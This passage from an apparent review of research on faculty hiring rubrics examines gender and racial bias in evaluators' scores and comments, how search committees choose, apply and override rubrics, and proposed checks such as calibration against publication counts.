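The H-index may itself favour men. Blair-Loy, Reynders and Cech point out that men cite their own work much more often than women do, and that the index does not adjust for years without publications, such as after family leave. A woman with an H-index of 11 may therefore be as productive as a man with 14, so comparing her with a man who also has 11 would hide some of the bias.

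Andersson, Hagberg and Hägg (2021), in *Gender Bias Impacts Top-Merited Candidates*, used a fuller measure of research records to examine applications for research posts at the Karolinska Institutet, a Swedish medical university. The measure combined seven items, including the share of papers on which the applicant was first or last author and the share in leading journals of the field. They compared it with the merit scores that outside reviewers gave.

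Among 186 applicants for assistant professorships, each extra point on this measure raised a man's merit score by 0.52 and a woman's by 0.17. Women with records below about 2.8 points, which is close to the average, scored higher than comparable men, and women with stronger records scored lower. Men and women had similar merit scores overall. Among applicants for more senior posts, the difference was not significant.

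So the reviewers treated men and women differently even when the comparison controlled for authorship and journals, but the pattern was the reverse of the one in the engineering department, where women with few citations did worst. The Swedish result makes it less likely that better controls would remove every difference between men and women. It also suggests that the pattern depends on the measure or the institution, so one department's result doesn't reliably predict which women will be disadvantaged elsewhere.

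Other researchers could test some of these explanations by adding journals and authorship order to the engineering data. Blair-Loy and colleagues can't publish the full data because readers might identify the candidates, but researchers can apply for access.

### What evaluators wrote

On average, three evaluators commented on each candidate. The researchers removed pronouns and other signs of gender from the comments before classifying them, so their expectations about women couldn't easily affect the coding. The table shows the share of candidates who received at least one comment of each kind. It leaves out two men because the department had lost the comments about them.

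| Type of comment | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Positive about publications | 86% | 63% |
| Negative about publications | 25% | 50% |
| Standout language, such as "outstanding" | 32% | 9% |
| Doubt-raising | 25% | 13% |

The first three differences are statistically significant, though the one in standout language is barely so. That difference is between 9 of 28 men and 3 of 32 women. An exact test, which suits such small numbers better than the test the researchers used, gives a p-value of almost exactly .05.

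The comments match the scores, but they are not separate evidence of bias, because the same people wrote both after reading the same applications. These percentages also don't adjust for differences in the candidates' records. For example, one negative comment was that a candidate had only one paper from more than three years as a postdoctoral researcher, which may be accurate.

A doubt-raising comment starts with praise and then qualifies it, for example by praising a candidate's several publications and then complaining about the journals. Earlier research on recommendation letters had led Blair-Loy and colleagues to expect more of these comments about women, but men received more, though the difference was not significant. Men also received more praise, so there was more of it to qualify. The two coders agreed least often on this category, which makes its result the least reliable of the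 four.

### Why the overall impression showed no gap

Women scored about 0.4 points lower than men on both research criteria but only 0.1 points lower on overall impression. Blair-Loy and colleagues suggest that women's higher scores for contributions to diversity made up for their lower research scores.

The averages fit this explanation if evaluators gave the five specific criteria roughly equal weight. With equal weights, men average 2.94 across the five and women 2.86, a gap of 0.08. But the department strongly valued research, and if the two research criteria had counted for 80% of the total, the gap would have been about 0.3. The scores can't show which weights evaluators used, because the margin of error on the overall gap is about plus or minus 0.34 points.

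In NIH grant review, by contrast, Erosheva and colleagues found that the gap in overall scores between Black and white applicants was about as large as they would expect from the criterion scores. The engineering professors could choose how to weight the criteria, and may have done so in women's favour. If so, a scoring rule that gave most of the weight to research would have left women worse off.

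As in NIH review, evaluators may also have formed an overall opinion before they scored the criteria, even though the form listed overall impression last.

### Checking one criterion against an outside measure

Blair-Loy and colleagues recommend keeping rubrics and also using them to look for bias. They propose that evaluators first agree on the criteria and their weights, and include at least one "calibration category", a criterion that someone can check against an independent number. Research productivity is one, because anyone can count a candidate's articles.

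Everyone then scores the candidates independently. Before the meeting, members of the search committee compare the productivity scores with the outside measure. They open the discussion by presenting the results and pointing out large mismatches and candidates on whom the evaluators disagreed. The department then discusses each candidate as a whole, using the scores to inform the decision but not to determine it.

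If a woman's publications predicted a score of 3.5 but her evaluators gave her an average of 2.9, the committee would point this out at the meeting, and the evaluators who had marked her down would have to explain why. They might have a good reason, such as her minor role in most of the papers, or they might realise that they had underrated her. This check addresses a problem that early criteria do not, since professors can agree that productivity matters and still score it unfairly.

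Blair-Loy and colleagues describe department meetings that started with scores and comments, but not with this kind of comparison, which the researchers made in their own analysis. The department's rubric also had no weights. The study therefore helps show why a check might be useful, but doesn't test whether it works.

A single search would usually not reveal a bias against women as a group. A rough calculation from the published margin of error suggests that a department with about 15 semifinalists would detect a gap of 0.36 points only about a third of the time. Combining several years of searches, as the researchers did, would work better.

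Mismatches for individual candidates would be common even without bias. Gender, seniority and number of articles together explained 26% of the variation in productivity scores, and a typical score was about 0.4 points away from the prediction. If the committee raised every mismatch of that size, it would discuss a large share of the candidates, and evaluators might start ignoring the warnings.

The check also can't cover every criterion. Scores for research impact showed a gap as large as the one in productivity, but they were not significantly correlated with the number of articles or the H-index. Blair-Loy and colleagues suspect that evaluators were guessing how much impact these mostly junior candidates would have in the future. At the time of hiring, no outside number can show whether such a guess is fair. Teaching ability and potential for collaboration are similarly hard to check.

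Evaluators who know their scores will be compared with article counts may start basing their scores on those counts. This would remove the mismatches, but it would also reward people who publish many minor papers and carry any bias in the counts into the scores.

Andersson and colleagues also propose using a calculated research record to check reviewers, and they too acknowledge that publication measures can be biased. They suggest correcting the measure for known differences in how often people cite men and women in each field. Blair-Loy, Reynders and Cech favour leaving out self-citations, which is easier but doesn't help candidates who have taken time away from research.

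## How committees choose, apply and override rubrics

In *Do Rubrics Live up to Their Promise?*, Culpepper, White-Lewis and colleagues (2023) followed five American faculty searches. All five committees settled on a rubric before they evaluated anyone and used it to narrow the pool of applicants. They tended to rely on it less as they got closer to choosing a person.

### Five searches from first meeting to final vote

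The searches were for tenured or tenure-track posts at four universities. A researcher quietly observed 64 committee meetings, department meetings and job talks (the lectures finalists give). The team also read the rubrics and job advertisements and interviewed the committee chairs. To protect the participants, the team replaced each department's specialism with a neighbouring one.

| Committee | Rubric | How it used the scores | Candidates put forward |
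|---|---|---|---|
| Microbiology | 15 criteria, 60 points | Totals decided the shortlist | A Latino man |
| Chemical engineering | 4 equally weighted areas, 20 points | Discussed anyone with 14 points, or with top marks in one area | Two white women |
| Environmental engineering | 10 criteria, 18 points | Interviewed those with the highest averages, plus a few who excited the members | None (the search failed) |
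| Developmental psychology | Research and teaching, averaged to a score out of 5 | Looked closely at averages of 3.5 or more, and at all minority candidates | A white woman and an Asian woman |
| Plant biology | 6 criteria, 60 points | Each member drew up a personal top five | A white man |

The microbiology, chemical engineering and psychology rubrics gave credit for work on diversity, and of the five searches, only those three put forward women or minority candidates. Culpepper and colleagues think the criteria probably contributed. But three searches picked at random from the five would be these same three one time in ten, and the departments differed in many other ways.

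The study by Culpepper and colleagues is good evidence of how committees use rubrics, but weak evidence of how much bias rubrics remove. It had no comparison group of committees without rubrics. The researchers also lacked the applicants' demographic details and saw only some of the scores, so they couldn't check whether equally qualified applicants received different scores. When they write that bias seemed to influence a search, they often mean that committee members left something vague, which left room for bias.

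### One criterion, several meanings

The chemical engineers' rubric included "fit" as a criterion, defined as clear synergies with the department's research strengths. Some members called a candidate a poor fit because nobody in the department did that kind of research, and others because the department already had an expert in the area. Together, these readings could rule out almost anyone, so a member could apply different standards to different applicants under the same criterion.

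The committees kept more closely to other criteria because they had settled what would count as evidence. The psychologists decided in advance whether unsuccessful grant applications counted towards a candidate's potential to attract funding. The plant biologists defined both "recent" and "grant activity". When one of them complained that a candidate hadn't won huge grants, colleagues replied that the candidate's field didn't need them, which brought the discussion back to the rubric.

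The chemical engineers also practised on sample applications first. They agreed, for example, that one recent paper as first author earned at least a 3 for productivity. Later, one member gave a candidate 46 points when the other four gave between 26 and 30 (apparently out of 50, with each of the rubric's ten sub-items scored separately). The committee stopped to find out why, and its scores were closer together afterwards. Discussing outlying scores in this way reduces noise, but it reduces bias only if the outlier was the biased one, because a group can also converge on a biased standard.

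In environmental engineering, comparing scores exposed deliberate favouritism. One member had rated a candidate's research much higher than the others did, and admitted doing so on purpose to get the candidate discussed, because "they do [research] like me". The candidate did not advance. Setting criteria early hadn't prevented the inflated score, but it was visible because several members had scored the same criterion separately.

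Another member of that committee remarked, almost as a joke, that they had given everybody zero for service. Nobody followed this up. A criterion on which everyone gets the same score can't affect the ranking, so this member had effectively removed service from the rubric without asking anyone. Milder versions of this are probably common. Suppose research and teaching are each worth up to five points, and an evaluator gives research scores from 1 to 5 but only 3s and 4s for teaching. Two candidates can then differ by four points on research but only one on teaching, so research will usually determine their order even though the rubric weights the two equally.

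Points can also weight criteria in ways the committee didn't intend. The environmental engineers gave at most one point for service, the same as for applying before the preferred date. Three of their 18 points were for "promise" and "other", which were left to personal impressions. In microbiology, the chair said that most of the faculty cared most about teaching, but only three of the 15 criteria, worth 12 of the 60 points, had teaching in their names.

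### When the scores stop counting

In the later stages, four of the five committees discussed things that weren't on their rubrics. A psychology finalist gave a good teaching demonstration, and teaching was on the rubric, but the department marked her down because she seemed "lackluster" in her interview. The chemical engineers worried about a woman's energy levels, and talked about whether finalists had champions in the department or were "too green". In three searches, members preferred candidates with Western accents and cited language barriers for the others, although no rubric covered communication style.

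The chemical engineers and the psychologists also raised different points about different finalists. The psychologists discussed some finalists' research, funding and teaching, but debated why others wanted to leave their current jobs. UMD ADVANCE's reading list, *Faculty Hiring*, describes related work on five search committees, in which O'Meara and colleagues found that members' judgements of how risky a candidate was became mixed up with social biases.

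Culpepper and colleagues give a sensible reason for some of this. If the rubric has worked, the finalists are about equally good on its criteria, and the committee has to find something else to separate them. But the new criteria were unwritten, and stereotypes easily influence impressions of energy or communication. Culpepper and colleagues recommend a second rubric for the interview stage. The committee could write it before meeting the finalists, which would restore most of the intended benefit of early commitment.

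Few committees seem to commit to scoring criteria before reading applications. For *Lessons Learned*, Fleming and Borrego (2023) interviewed 16 people from 11 science and engineering search committees at the University of Texas at Austin. Five committees had used a rubric to choose whom to interview first. Only two used one later, when they asked every candidate the same questions over Zoom and scored the answers on research, teaching and diversity. The advice to commit early therefore tends to affect the longlist, while the final hiring decision remains mostly an overall judgement.

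### Why some committees refuse

The university's workshop for search committees recommended rubrics as a way to reduce bias, and committees that used them mostly gave that reason. Committees that refused usually said their candidates came from fields with different habits, such as publishing often or publishing rarely but in more influential journals. One chair would use a rubric only to compare "apples and apples". Another thought it too difficult to score research, teaching and service and then weigh them against each other.

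These are real difficulties, but a committee without a rubric faces them too. It still has to choose between a candidate with many modest papers and one with a few influential ones, even if it can't say how it would compare them. Fleming and Borrego found that committees without rubrics ranked candidates, let each member nominate a set number of favourites, or asked who would make a good colleague. With a rubric, members could instead rate how productive each candidate is by the standards of the candidate's field. This takes a specialist's judgement, but members answer the same question about everyone. Fleming and Borrego also think that some objectors imagined a rubric as only a count of publications.

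The committee chair usually made the decision, and most junior members went along with it. One exception was a junior member who drafted a rubric that the whole committee adopted. This person reported that scoring candidates had drawn attention to strengths other than publications and grant money. The account is encouraging, but it comes from the rubric's author.

Most committees with rubrics did not state any weights, though one gave research 50%, teaching 25% and work on diversity 25%. Some rejected anyone who got the lowest score in any category, which almost always happened because of a poor diversity statement. This rule lets a single category decide an application, whatever its official weight.

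### Choosing what counts as merit

A committee can define its criteria well, apply them evenly and still disadvantage a group through its choice of criteria. Blair-Loy, Reynders and Cech argue that this happens throughout academic science because scientists share distorted ideas of merit. One is that excellence means individual brilliance and confident self-promotion. Another is that a serious scientist puts research before everything else, including family. Their evidence comes from a study of more than 500 faculty at one research university and a survey of 7,000 academic scientists.

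They argue that these ideas affect a rubric before anyone fills it in, by influencing what the committee lists and how it measures each item. A department that values brilliance will give several lines to research and one or none to mentoring. If it measures impact by the H-index, it also counts self-citation and an uninterrupted career as merit. The same ideas can then affect the scoring. Blair-Loy, Reynders and Cech describe a life sciences search in which committee members thought studies of minority populations were "too narrow" and gave low scores to some minority candidates who did that research.

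A slanted criterion can produce biased results even when evaluators apply it to everyone in the same way. This is a serious problem for prior commitment, because committing to such a criterion early makes it harder to change. The chemical engineers listed a prestigious research award in their rubric, and some members then treated it as enough to advance a candidate who hadn't scored highly elsewhere. Checking whether someone has an award leaves no room for biased interpretation, but Culpepper and colleagues cite evidence of bias in who receives such awards.

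The order in which a committee applies its criteria also matters. In *Making the Band*, White-Lewis, O'Meara and colleagues (2024) asked 315 mechanical engineering professors to judge ten fictional CVs for a faculty post without a rubric. Five candidates had ten publications and five had six. Names suggested each candidate's race and gender. The table shows the percentage of professors who placed each candidate in their top three.

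| Candidate | Ten publications | Six publications |
|---|---|---|
| Black woman | 68% | 7% |
| White woman | 61% | 16% |
| Black man | 46% | 13% |
| White men (two in each group) | 32% and 26% | 9% and 5% |

Most professors sorted the candidates by publications first and considered identity only among those who remained. The Black woman with ten publications was the most popular candidate, while the one with six was among the least popular. Each name always came with the same CV, so details of the CVs may explain some of these differences, although 12 specialists had helped make them comparable. The professors also knew that this was a survey and may have wanted to look fair.

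White-Lewis and colleagues note that screening on publications first excludes people who had less access to well-funded laboratories and networks, even if the committee would have welcomed them at the next step. A life sciences programme at the University of California, Los Angeles assesses candidates' mentoring of minority students before their publications. Neither order is neutral, so committees have good reason to choose one deliberately. White-Lewis and colleagues advise committees to decide before the review how they will sort candidates and when they will consider identity and contributions to diversity.

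Having to write criteria down makes it harder for a committee to use a criterion it couldn't defend. Some professors openly wrote that they had moved a candidate up for being a woman or from a minority. American employment law prohibits hiring decisions based on race or gender, as White-Lewis and colleagues point out, so a committee could not put that rule in its rubric. It could, however, give credit for a record of mentoring, which anyone can have.

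### Keeping a criterion on which groups differ

Dropping a criterion because it favours one group can be a mistake. If publications, for example, predict who will produce good research, a committee that ignores them will choose less well. It may also rely instead on cruder signs of quality, such as the reputation of a candidate's university, which could favour the same group even more.

A department can check a criterion the same way it would check an interview, by comparing how people with equal scores perform later. If women do better than men with the same score, the criterion underrates women, and the department should correct it or give it less weight. But if the department judges success by citations, the distortion that Blair-Loy, Reynders and Cech describe would affect both the scores and the measure of later performance, and an unfair criterion could look fair.

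Even a criterion that passes the check can exclude more of a group than later performance would justify. Take the figures that Sackett and colleagues give for work sample tests, a validity of 0.33 and a gap of 0.67 standard deviations between Black and white applicants. If applicants with the same score perform equally well whatever their race, the expected gap in performance is:

0.33 × 0.67 = 0.22 standard deviations

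An employer who passes the top 20% of white applicants on the test would pass about 7% of Black applicants. If the employer could foresee job performance and select on that instead, again passing 20% of white applicants, about 14% of Black applicants would pass. The test passes fewer Black applicants because it captures only a small part of what makes people good at the job, while the full gap in test scores affects who passes. The calculation assumes normal distributions and an unbiased measure of performance.

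So there is a case for keeping a criterion that predicts performance, but not for relying on it alone. The best solution is to find other criteria that predict about as well with a smaller gap. This is sometimes possible. Integrity tests, for example, predict almost as well as work samples with a much smaller gap. A committee hiring one professor a year has far too little data to check this itself and would have to rely on evidence from elsewhere, but there is little evidence on faculty hiring.

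### Physics admissions before and after a rubric

A rubric can change what reviewers pay attention to even if it doesn't bind the final decision. *Making graduate admissions in physics more equitable* (Young, Tollefson and Caballero, 2023) describes how Michigan State University reformed admission to its physics doctoral programme. The programme's rubric covered 18 measures, including grades, test scores, research experience, personal qualities and fit with the programme.

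*Rubric-based holistic review represents a change from traditional graduate admissions approaches* (2021) analyses seven years of the department's admissions, four before the rubric and three after. The researchers trained a computer model to predict who got in. The model worked well enough to trust for the first four years, and it showed that faculty had relied mainly on grade averages and scores in the physics GRE, a standardised subject test. The researchers couldn't build a working model for the three years with the rubric, even after adjusting the data and methods several times.

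They take this as a sign that the rubric changed how faculty chose. If two numbers had still driven most decisions, a model should have found them again. But the model could also have failed because it had three years of applications to learn from instead of four, or because decisions had simply become more erratic. The failure is evidence that faculty moved away from their old habits, but we can infer little from it about whether they treated equally qualified applicants more equally.

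The rubric scores still differed between groups. Applicants from smaller and less prestigious universities scored lower for the physics GRE, and women scored higher for volunteer work in academia. Counting volunteer work gives women credit that the old process probably ignored, much as the engineering department's rubric did with contributions to diversity. Whether that makes admissions fairer depends on whether volunteer work should be a criterion, which the scores can't show.

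### Equal ratings, unequal rewards

Bias can also enter after everyone has finished scoring. Pay decisions are a clear example, because in many companies one manager rates an employee and another sets the pay rise. In a 2008 study, the management researcher Emilio Castilla examined a large service organisation that worked this way. Women, ethnic minorities and employees born outside the United States got smaller pay rises than white men with the same ratings, in the same job and unit, with the same supervisor and similar education and experience (summarised in Castilla and Benard, 2010, *The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations*).

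The ratings were the strongest predictor of pay rises, but managers gave different rises to employees with equal ratings. This evidence is observational, so the employees may have differed in ways the company's records missed. A formula that converted ratings into rises would have removed this gap, but not any bias in the ratings themselves.

Castilla and Benard then tested whether a company's stated values affect such decisions. In the first of three experiments, 229 people, mostly business students with management experience, divided a bonus pool of $1,000 among three fictional employees. A man and a woman were both rated 4 out of 5 and had comments of similar quality, which the researchers swapped between them for half of the participants. The researchers included a second man, rated 3, to disguise the study's purpose.

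Half of the participants read that the company rewarded people fairly and based bonuses entirely on performance. They gave the man $46 more than the woman on average. The other half read that the company evaluated people regularly and left bonuses to the manager's discretion. They gave the woman $51 more on average. The difference between the two groups was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001), and the main finding was consistent across all three experiments, which had 445 participants altogether.

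The two groups in this experiment departed from equal treatment by about the same amount, in opposite directions. The comparison group wasn't neutral, since it read about managers' discretion. Talk of merit may have made people favour the man, or talk of discretion may have made them favour the woman. A third group that read no statement of values could have separated these explanations. Without one, the result doesn't prove that talk of merit increases bias, though people often cite it as proof.

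Castilla and Benard suggest that stressing merit makes managers feel objective and so act more freely on their biases. They base this partly on Uhlmann and Cohen's 2007 work. In the 2020 replication, making people feel objective had the opposite effect and led men to rate the woman higher. This makes their explanation doubtful, even if the bonus result is sound.

Whatever the cause, participants who had just read that bonuses depended entirely on performance gave different bonuses to two people with the same rating. They had a principle but no rule for applying it. Many job advertisements and hiring policies state similar principles, and a committee that adopts one has not yet committed to any criteria.

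### Changing the rules midway

Forbidding any departure from a rubric also has drawbacks. A committee can't foresee every strength. For example, the rubric may count only papers when an applicant has built software that a whole field uses. Some criteria also turn out to be wrong, and a committee may learn from its first interviews that a skill it considered essential takes a week to pick up. UMD ADVANCE's *Constructing Clear Candidate Evaluation Criteria and Using Rubrics in Candidate Evaluation* accordingly tells committees to treat scores as a basis for discussion and not as the only way to decide who advances.

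Shifting criteria looks the same as learning from the applications. The chemical engineering committee had agreed to discuss anyone with top marks in research, teaching, institutional stewardship or fit, but so many candidates qualified that it ran out of time. The chair then said that a 5 for the diversity statement, which came under stewardship, shouldn't earn as much discussion as a 5 for research. This seems to have been an honest response to the workload, but it lowered the weight of one criterion after the scores were in, and the candidates who lost further discussion were those who had scored highest on it.

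In plant biology, some members wanted to advance a candidate they believed to be Black, who could have added to the department's diversity. Others objected that the candidate didn't meet the written criteria and was getting special treatment because of race. The members agreed that the candidate could support a diverse student body as a teacher, but the rubric didn't include that, and the candidate did not advance. In this case the early criteria prevented a late change, as prior commitment is meant to do, whether one sees the result as fair or as the loss of a good candidate because of a poor rubric.

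A reasonable compromise is to let panels change the rubric if they record the reason and apply the change to every applicant. Suppose three finalists have totals of 17, 16 and 15, and the panel discovers that the third has valuable experience in industry. If it adds three points for this to the third finalist alone, that finalist wins with 18. If it scores all three on industry experience, it may find that the first also has some, which it had overlooked while thinking about the third. If the three get 2, 0 and 3 points, their totals become 19, 16 and 18, and the first finalist still wins.

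To be thorough, the panel would also have to reconsider rejected applicants, some of whom may have industrial experience they didn't mention because nobody asked. That is a lot of work late in a search, but it usefully discourages trivial changes to the rubric.

A panel can pick a new criterion on which it knows its favourite will score best, so applying that criterion to everyone doesn't make it impartial. Written reasons help a little, because colleagues can ask whether the panel would have added the criterion if it had helped someone else. A stronger safeguard would be to let someone who hasn't seen the applications decide whether the job requires the criterion. Keeping the original totals alongside the new ones would at least show whether the change altered the result.

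The same principle applies to second looks. The psychologists reviewed all minority candidates again, whatever their scores, in case the first reading had been biased. A second look also corrects ordinary bad luck, but only for the candidates who get one. If a candidate has a 30% chance of passing on any single reading, a second independent reading raises the chance of passing at least once to 51%. Rereading everyone just below the cut-off would correct the same errors for all groups, though it would miss a minority candidate whom a biased reader had marked far too low.

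UMD ADVANCE's brief also tells committees to compare the diversity of the pool before and after scoring to see whether the criteria may be biased. This comparison is useful as a warning, but acting on it in the same search would mean changing the criteria after seeing whom they exclude. Doing so would also treat any difference between groups as bias.

Committees can avoid much of this difficulty by waiting until the next search to apply what they learn. Arevalo, Sato and colleagues, in *Equitable faculty hiring*, describe how faculty at the University of California wrote rubrics for hiring teaching professors and revised them over three years. Each year, a group of six to ten people used the rubrics in searches and reported what had gone wrong. A change made between searches can still favour a type of person, but the committee doesn't yet know which applicants it will help.
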